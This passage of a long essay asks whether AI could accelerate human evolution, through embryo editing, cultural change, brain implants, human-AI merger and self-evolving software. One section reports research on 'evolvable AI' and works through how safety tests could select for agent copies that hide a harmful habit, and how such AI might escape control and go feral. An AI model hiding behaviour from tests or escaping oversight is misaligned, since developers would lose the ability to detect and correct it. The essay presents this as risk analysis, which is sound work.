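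AI therefore looks most useful for editing and for iterated selection, which don't yet work in people, and least useful for the embryo selection that clinics already sell.

### Waiting for the children to grow up

AI can shorten the research needed to develop a new editing method, but doctors would still have to follow the first children to adulthood. Suppose the research takes ten years and the follow-up takes twenty. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the whole project would take 21 years instead of 30. For diseases of old age, the wait is much longer. Someone born in 2026 from an embryo edited to prevent Alzheimer's disease would not reach the age of highest risk until about the end of the century.

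Developers could reduce this delay by testing edits in animals or cells, or by studying adults who naturally carry the same variants. Natural carriers provide good evidence about a single variant, since some of them are already old. They provide much less evidence about ten edits together, because hardly anyone has all ten variants. Developers could also offer the method without waiting, as the companies selling embryo selection have done. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was unproven and that clinics should not use it yet.

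How many people use these methods depends on money, comfort and opinion. According to D'Agostino, an IVF cycle starts at around $15,000, one company charges $2,500 to screen each embryo, and another sells a combined plan for about $40,000. AI might make the analysis cheaper, but most of the cost and nearly all the discomfort come from IVF. Eggs grown from stem cells would change this by letting couples create many embryos without hormone injections or surgery. Henry Greely, a critic of polygenic editing, predicted a decade ago that fertile couples would eventually have their children this way.

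Public approval of embryo screening depends on its purpose. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* reports a survey of about 1,400 Americans in which 81 per cent approved of screening embryos for cancer risk and 77 per cent for schizophrenia, but fewer approved of screening for traits that are not diseases. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13 to 28 per cent approved of testing embryos for intelligence. These views could change. Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval rose sharply afterwards.

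Consent is an obstacle that research can't remove. The child can't agree to the choice, and neither can later generations who inherit an edit. Parents always make decisions without their children's consent, including the decision to have them. But Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, worries that parents who have paid for a particular trait will treat the child as a product that ought to show it. He recommends that policymakers consider a ban, with possible exceptions later for serious diseases that start in adulthood.

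### Law

Embryo screening and editing are regulated very differently. Clinics in the United States may screen embryos for almost anything, but each year Congress adds a clause to the budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any clinical trial involving embryos with deliberate heritable changes. In Britain, clinics may not implant edited embryos, and a national regulator decides which embryo tests they may use. In 2025 a coalition of gene-therapy societies called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing.

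People with enough money can go to another country. The start-up Preventive has explored working in the United Arab Emirates. It says it wants to prevent serious hereditary disease and will not treat patients until the method is safe. Greely told D’Agostino that a couple of million dollars would pay for a facility that could make a few germline edits, and that international rules with real force are "almost impossible". He Jiankui went to prison for three years under a Chinese law that did not directly mention editing.

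Bans are therefore unlikely to prevent every edited birth, but they are a bigger obstacle to evolutionary change. A secret clinic might produce a handful of edited children, but changing a population would take millions of edited births. That would require ordinary clinics, public approval, and probably insurers or governments willing to pay.

### The charge of eugenics

In the early twentieth century, eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. Their ideas led to forced sterilisation and then to mass murder. Critics see similarities to eugenics in both embryo selection and gene editing. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American campaign group, discussed the *Nature* paper under the heading of eugenics in *Briefly Noted* and regretted that the scientists who replied to the paper had left the subject out.

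Defenders answer that eugenics was evil because it was coercive. The state decided who was fit to be a parent, whereas couples who screen embryos decide for themselves, and nobody is sterilised or killed. On this view, stopping them would itself interfere with reproduction. This is a good defence of letting parents choose, but it is less helpful to people who think parents have a duty to choose well. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, has argued since 2001 that parents ought to select the child with the best prospects.

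Robert Sparrow, in *A not so new eugenics*, argues that such a duty leads back to something close to the world the old eugenicists wanted. If there is a best child to have, every couple ought to want much the same kind of child, and those who refuse are doing wrong. Prejudice can also affect which child has the best prospects, so in a racist society the same reasoning would favour lighter skin. Savulescu can reply that a moral duty need not be a legal one, just as people ought to keep their promises to friends but the police don't enforce them. That rules out the worst of the old eugenics, but parents could still face a good deal of social pressure.

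Private choices can also change a population without anyone intending it. Under China's one-child policy, so many couples chose sons that the country now has over 30 million more men than women. Denmark began offering every pregnant woman free screening for Down syndrome in 2004, and the number of children born with it halved.

The reply based on reproductive choice is strongest when few people use these methods and those who do want different traits, because the average genetic change is then close to zero. For AI to speed up human evolution enormously this way, most couples would have to select or edit embryos and want much the same traits. Denmark's experience suggests that this can happen without compulsion, but the test there was free and reliable, it covered a single condition, and most parents responded to the result in the same way.

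## Could AI change humanity through selection, culture or merger with machines?

Embryo selection and gene editing change people's genes on purpose. AI could change them without anyone intending it, by influencing who has children. It might also speed up cultural change or become part of people's bodies.

### Matchmakers and artificial friends

In 2024 the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks reviewed how AI might affect human evolution in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*. In Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, he explained that he had asked what would happen if people simply lived among many kinds of AI, leaving aside scenarios in which AI wipes people out or absorbs them into cyborgs. According to Neuroscience News, he compares people's interactions with AI to relationships between species. By that comparison, a program that teaches a child to read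 is like a species that helps its partner, and an app that wastes hours of its users' time is like a parasite.

AI already helps people find partners, and some people treat chatbots as friends or lovers. These habits affect evolution only if people with different genes end up having different numbers of children. If a dating app changed who married whom but not how many children each person had, the population's average height would stay the same. Pairing tall people with tall people would only produce more very tall and very short children.

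Brooks suggests that attention span and personality could shift and that brains could shrink. A brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a smaller one might be an advantage if machines did much of the remembering and planning. But saving energy mattered most when food was scarce, and caesareans have made large heads less dangerous in childbirth. A shrinking trend would also be hard to attribute to AI, because García-Vallejo and Mejía (2026), in *The evolutionary singularity*, put the peak of European brain size 10,000 to 20,000 years ago and say nobody has a clear explanation for the decline.

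The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of how fast selection could change a trait. Suppose a quarter of people take to AI companions, have half as many children as everyone else, and score one standard deviation higher on a liking for solitude. Suppose also that this trait has a heritability of 0.4. Parents, counted once per child, then average 0.11 standard deviations below the population mean, so the trait falls by 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.04 standard deviations per generation. That is a little faster than the changes Byars predicted in Framingham. Births would drop by an eighth, but the trait would take roughly 600 to 700 years to fall by one standard deviation.

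In this example people come to like solitude less, but in *Smaller brains?* (2024), Brooks imagines nearly the opposite, with descendants who are less lonely but more solitary after many generations. That could happen if AI friends kept solitary people happy and healthy enough to raise families. So even the direction of change depends on whether AI companions replace human partners or help people find and keep them. Chatbot companions have been common for only a few years, so nobody can yet compare how many children users and non-users have over their lifetimes.

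Brooks thinks the genetic effects will probably be small. According to SciTechDaily, he concludes that AI will affect individual lives and culture much more than gene frequencies. He also warns that biologists struggle to predict evolution even in organisms they keep under controlled conditions.

### When culture does the adapting

Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, argue that culture has already overtaken genes as the main force in human evolution. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Waring says people inherit useful skills, institutions and technologies from one another, and that these solve problems much faster than genes do. Glasses, for example, correct short sight at once, without any genetic change.

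Waring and Wood also argue that as people come to depend on things like hospitals and school systems, which nobody can run alone, their survival depends more on which group they belong to. In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021), they concluded that inheritance is moving from genes to culture, and that the unit that adapts is moving from the individual to the organised group. This would be a major evolutionary transition, in which formerly separate replicating units become parts of a larger one, as cells did in multicellular bodies.

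There is good evidence that cultural evolution is faster than biological evolution. Rates of change can look misleadingly high when measured over short periods. Gingerich showed this for biological evolution, and the archaeologist Charles Perreault found the same effect in tools and pottery. But when Perreault compared archaeological and fossil records over similar lengths of time in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), culture still changed faster, even after he allowed for differences in generation length.

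It is harder to show that culture now matters more than genes. Nautilus reports that Waring and Wood propose measuring the transition in both people's traits and their fitness, meaning their success in surviving and having children. One way would be to estimate how much of the variation in lifespan comes from genetic differences and how much from cultural ones, then check whether the cultural share grows over the decades. They plan a long-term project to collect data, and their earlier preprint, *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, includes a mathematical model.

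Culture's share of variation can be a misleading guide to how much people depend on it, though. Suppose genetic differences account for 20 units of variance in lifespan and differences between health systems account for 30, so culture's share is 60 per cent. If every country then built an equally good health system, culture's share would fall to zero, although everyone would now depend on those systems. In a remark quoted by ScienceAlert, Waring asks whether a person's genes or country matters more for how their life turns out, and the answer depends partly on how unequal countries are.

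His question is also about wellbeing, which can be high where evolutionary fitness is low. South Koreans live more than twenty years longer than people in Niger, but women in Niger have about six children on average, while women in South Korea have fewer than one. Ranking cultures by health would therefore give a very different order from ranking them by number of children. Waring and Wood do not equate cultural evolution with progress, and Wood says in Tech Explorist's *Culture could be reshaping human evolution right now* that it can have "brutal consequences".

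All of this began long before AI. Until recently, people learned their culture from other people, directly or through things like books. Now AI can also take part in creating new ideas, choosing among them and passing them on. An image generator can produce designs that no artist drew, a recommendation system influences which songs people hear, and a chatbot can teach a child algebra.

The board game Go allows a rare comparison of culture before and after AI. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After AI programs surpassed the best humans in 2016, players began to choose clearly better moves and tried more moves that nobody had recorded before. This change took a few years rather than generations. But Go has a definite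 winner, so players could easily tell that the programs' moves were good, whereas people can't check a new way of bringing up children so quickly.

AI can also make culture less varied. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write short stories. Readers preferred the stories written with ideas from a language model, but these stories were more like one another. If millions of people take their ideas from a few models, a good idea can spread quickly, but people may have fewer ideas to choose from later. AI therefore probably speeds up the spread of culture more reliably than it speeds up invention.

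### Brains joined to computers

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that people will begin to merge with machines in the 2030s, when microscopic robots called nanobots will connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud. He expects the extra computing power to work as an additional layer of brain, making minds "many millions-fold" larger by 2045.

Today's brain implants do something much simpler. Electrodes record nearby brain cells while a person tries to move or speak, and a computer learns which patterns of activity match each movement or sound. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in January 2026 that 21 people were enrolled in its trials. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, moves a cursor by thinking. The table compares his results with those from two speech implants, described in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*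 (Willett and colleagues, 2023) and *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card and colleagues, 2024).

| Implant | Electrodes | Speed with the implant | Usual speed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, cursor control | 1,024 | 8 bits per second | about 10 bits per second with a mouse |
| Willett and colleagues, speech | 128 in the speech area | 62 words per minute | about 160 words per minute |
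| Card and colleagues, speech | 256 | about 32 words per minute, 97.5% correct | about 160 words per minute |

For someone who can't move or speak, these results are remarkable. Chinese trials have had similar success. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) reports that within two or three weeks of his operation, a man who had lost all four limbs could play chess and racing games, controlling them almost as fast as people use a touch pad. But the implants restore abilities that most people already have, and they still work more slowly than a hand or a voice.

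An implant would need far more connections to extend a healthy mind. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from a thousand channels to a million would take ten doublings, or about 70 years, and going from a thousand to one for every neuron would take 26 doublings, or more than 180 years. With one doubling a year, 10 and 26 years would be enough. Kurzweil would expect nanobots to break the trend, much as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, but nobody has connected a person's brain to a computer with nanobots.

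Hardware problems make a smooth trend less certain. Most of the threads in Arbaugh's implant slipped out of his brain within weeks, and Neuralink had to change its software to recover the lost performance. Brains are soft and move slightly inside the skull, whereas most electrodes are stiff. According to CGTN's *Chinese researchers develop stretchable electrodes for long-term stable brain-computer interfaces* (2026), a team in Beijing has made an electrode that stretches with the tissue. This could make implants last longer, but it doesn't increase intelligence.

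AI's main contribution to brain-computer interfaces so far is decoding brain signals. In *Chinese scientists make brain-computer co-evolution possible for the first time*, Ling describes a system in which the user and the decoder adapt to each other, with a claimed hundredfold gain in efficiency. "Co-evolution" here means that one person and one machine learn together, without offspring inheriting the result.

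The closest thing to enhancement may be a 2018 experiment by Robert Hampson and colleagues. They recorded patterns of brain activity in epilepsy patients as they formed memories, then replayed each patient's own patterns through electrodes. Scores on short-term memory tests rose by about a third. This shows that stimulation can help with thinking as well as movement, though it is a long way from creating a mind millions of times larger.

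Adoption would take time too. Cochlear implants, which send sound signals directly to the nerve of the inner ear, took about four decades to reach a million people, even though they treat a common disability and the operation is fairly routine. Nanobots could spread faster if they needed no surgery. On present evidence, better implants for paralysed people are likely within years, but no measured trend supports a timetable for Kurzweil's merger.

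### Has technology outpaced natural evolution?

Two publications from 2026 treat the gap between technology and biology as a turning point for humanity. One is an article in *Science China Information Sciences*, which Rambler's *Эволюция человека не успевает за развитием ИИ, считают ученые* summarises. The human brain reached roughly its present size about 300,000 years ago. It runs on around 20 watts, its signals travel at 1 to 100 metres per second, and its cells fire at most 100 to 200 times a second. But developers can redesign an AI model and release it worldwide in weeks. The article calls this a mismatch in the pace of evolution and proposes that people use technology to develop their abilities faster than natural selection would.

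The figures are reasonable, but they compare genetic change with technical change, so they can't show that human evolution is speeding up. They may not show much of a problem either, since people with essentially the same brains went from stone tools to spacecraft by changing what they learned.

The article's advice on implants is more useful. It describes an "embodiment threshold", a gradual transition in which AI begins to form a loop with a person's body or nerves, as when a device reads a brain signal and responds to it. It proposes rules that would tighten when the technology reached certain levels, rather than on fixed dates. Past the embodiment threshold, for example, users would have the right to switch a device off at any time. The article also warns that if only rich people could afford the best devices, inequality would extend to the ability to think. Both the rules and the warning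 would make sense whether or not natural evolution had fallen behind.

García-Vallejo and Mejía, two scientists in Colombia, use the term "evolutionary singularity" for the point at which artificial evolution outpaces natural evolution. They expect a change of era around the 2040s and a successor they call *Homo tecnologicus*. To explain how people evolve, they use the extended evolutionary synthesis, a proposal by some biologists to widen evolutionary theory. It includes inheritance through genes, through chemical marks that affect how genes work, through behaviour, and through symbols such as language.

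This list shows how implants could last beyond one generation. Children can't inherit them through genes, but people can pass on instructions for making them through language and teaching. So García-Vallejo and Mejía are right that a future species could in some sense inherit technology.

They offer much less support for the claim that a singularity is coming. Their definition requires artificial evolution to outpace natural evolution, but they don't measure either, and by most measures artificial evolution pulled ahead long ago. Dog breeders, for example, produced the chihuahua far faster than natural selection would have. They base their date on what they call a consensus about the technological singularity, just after admitting that there is no general agreement. They review many technologies but offer no data or model of their own to show how those technologies would combine, how many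 people would use them or how fast the population would change. They also expect a new species while insisting that "we will never stop being human", and don't explain how both could be true.

### A new evolutionary individual

A more carefully argued possibility is that people and AI could become parts of one larger organism. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) compare the growing interdependence between humans and AI to the origin of complex cells. About two billion years ago, one microbe began to live inside another. At first both could presumably survive alone. Over time they came to depend on each other and began to reproduce together, so natural selection acted on the pair. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's usable energy. Human mitochondria keep only 37 genes of their own and can't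 live outside a cell.

Rainey and Hochberg think AI already affects human lives deeply enough to matter. heise online's *Research* gives partners and careers as examples. The Santa Fe Institute, where Hochberg is an external professor, describes the proposed mechanism as a deepening loop in which AI shapes how people think and behave and makes them more dependent on it. Eventually, selection might favour some combinations of people and AI over others.

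Mutual dependence alone would not make humans and AI a new individual. People depend on wheat, and modern wheat depends on farmers, but the two reproduce separately. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, bases its test on whether human–AI systems vary, reproduce and transmit their organisation, so that selection can act on the combination. Rainey hopes this test will help people tell whether AI is a tool, a partner or part of a new individual.

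To pass the test, a family might have an AI assistant that learned its habits over many years. The parents would give each child a copy at birth, which would help to raise the child and later be copied for the grandchildren. Assistants would differ between families, and if some helped their families to raise more children, those combinations of family and assistant would become more common.

Present-day AI is a poor fit for this. Millions of unrelated people use the same few models, so AI varies little from one household to the next. Companies replace the models every few months, so children won't grow up with the ones their parents used. Personal memory features could change this by letting an assistant build up a history with one user. But that history would also have to pass to the user's children and affect how many children they had.

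Selection could also act on larger groups. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, interprets the proposal to mean that competition between cultures could become faster competition between hybrids of culture and AI. This connects the proposal with Waring and Wood's theory. But selection among whole countries would be very slow, because there are only about 200 and new ones rarely form. Countries more often copy a successful rival's methods. Copying can be fast, but it spreads the methods rather than the whole human–AI combination.

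Even if such an individual did emerge, people might not like their place in it. Many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy, according to the announcement published by idw, a German science news service. Mitochondria have flourished in that nearly every complex cell contains them, but no person would want as little freedom as they have. Rainey and Hochberg think the outcome will depend more on how societies and governments shape the relationship than on the technology itself. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, likewise describes governance as deciding between cooperation and an unpredictable result. Rainey and Hochberg set no date, and a partnership that had to evolve over human generations would take centuries.

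### Software that evolves by itself

AI could evolve much faster without human involvement. In an April 2026 *PNAS* paper, Viktor Müller, Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues warned about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Szathmáry helped introduce the theory of major evolutionary transitions in a 1995 book with John Maynard Smith. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), only seven or eight such transitions have occurred in nearly four billion years, and evolvable AI might cause another.

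Software can in principle meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, lists research that provides some of the necessary capabilities, such as programs that search for better models by evolutionary methods and agents that can deploy themselves. Software could also avoid some of the delays of biological evolution, in which animals must mostly wait for a useful mutation. According to Stuff, a language model might predict which function it needs to survive, then find and add code for it. Bacteria similarly acquire genes from other species, but they can't plan ahead.

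The danger is that selection can favour behaviour that nobody wanted. Suppose engineers run safety tests on a million copies of an AI agent with a harmful habit, and one copy hides the habit. Each test deletes 99 per cent of the copies that show the habit but misses the one that hides it. That copy is about one in 10,000 of those left after the first test, one in 100 after the second, and half after the third. If the survivors then copy themselves, about half the new population will be deceptive, although the engineers were only trying to remove the habit. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in a similar way.

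Müller and colleagues therefore recommend controlling when AI systems can copy themselves, treating variants of a model like genetic material, and changing the selection pressures so that they don't favor deception. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute in Hungary, says evolvable systems may soon emerge.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July. His paper is titled "Domesticated, not feral", according to *Is evolvable AI a threat?* on prior probability. In earlier work, Boudry and Simon Friederich argued that natural selection produces selfishness because nothing but survival decides which organisms reproduce. They compared AI developers to dog breeders, who keep the animals that suit them, so they saw no general reason to expect AI models to become selfish. Müller and colleagues agree that AI under breeder-like control is less likely to cause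 a catastrophe, but fear that some of it could escape and go feral.

They therefore disagree largely about how long people will control copying. Breeding is not a perfect safeguard, since people have bred dogs that can barely breathe, and dingoes descend from domestic dogs that went wild. But a feral AI would need computers, electricity and a way to pay for them or steal them, and people could cut off many of these. Boudry's title calls evolvable AI "not yet" a Darwinian threat, so he allows that it could become one.

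None of this would make humans evolve faster, because the programs would be the ones evolving. Evolvable AI is part of the history of humanity only if we can regard the programs as our descendants.

### Descendants or replacements?

Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" and expected them to carry on human culture. He thought we should give them every advantage and bow out when we have no more to contribute, as parents eventually do.

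His case is stronger than it first sounds, because people don't value their descendants for carrying particular pieces of DNA. An ancestor fifteen generations back has only about a 3 per cent chance of having passed any DNA to a given living descendant, since each parent passes on only half of their genes. We still call that person an ancestor, just as we consider adopted children to be their parents' children. If what matters is the continuation of knowledge, language and affection, a machine that learned these from people might continue them better than a distant biological relative who had forgotten them all.

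Moravec also imagined a way for a person to become a machine. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a patient's brain, writes a program that behaves exactly as the layer does, connects it to the rest of the brain and removes the layer. It then moves on to the next layer, until the whole mind runs on a computer. The patient stays awake and notices no change. If this preserved the person, there would be no moment at which a human died and a machine took over. A population could make the same transition one person at a time, and any date chosen for when its members stopped being human and became replacements would be arbitrary.

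People who think AI would replace humanity, rather than speed up its evolution, can point to the Neanderthals. When modern humans spread through Europe about 45,000 years ago, tools improved and the population grew, but not because Neanderthals evolved faster. A related population replaced them, and they disappeared except for some DNA, which makes up roughly 2 per cent of many people's genomes today. An observer who measured only the intelligence of Europe's inhabitants might have missed the extinction.

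Stewart (2025) argues in *The human biological advantage over AI* that although AI may surpass people at almost every task, this would not make it their rightful successor. Human nervous systems let people feel pain, joy and love, and so appreciate how their actions affect the world. He thinks AI would lack this even if it became conscious. If he is right, a civilisation of machines could preserve every human book without caring about the contents.

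Moravec's supporters can question whether only a biological nervous system can feel. If a machine reproduced everything that nerves do, it is hard to see why the material should matter, and Stewart would need to explain what was missing. But whether our successors are good is a separate question from whether they are us. Even machines with rich emotional lives could be replacements for humans, as modern humans, who also had feelings, were for the Neanderthals.

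Moravec's surgeon scenario is the best example of change that could still count as human evolution in a broad sense, because every machine mind in it continues a particular human life. The case is weakest for a company's AI model, because learning from human writing in general doesn't make the model a continuation of anyone's life.

The hardest cases lie in between and needn't involve violence. Suppose people live comfortably among machines they regard as family, and couples have one child each on average. The population halves every generation, falling from 8.2 billion to 8 million after ten generations, or about 250 to 300 years. The machines speak human languages, look after the old and continue human science. Moravec could fairly say that the family had passed on everything it cared about. But the remaining 8 million people might have much the same bodies and genes as people in 2026,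 in which case humans would hardly have evolved, however fast the machines had changed.
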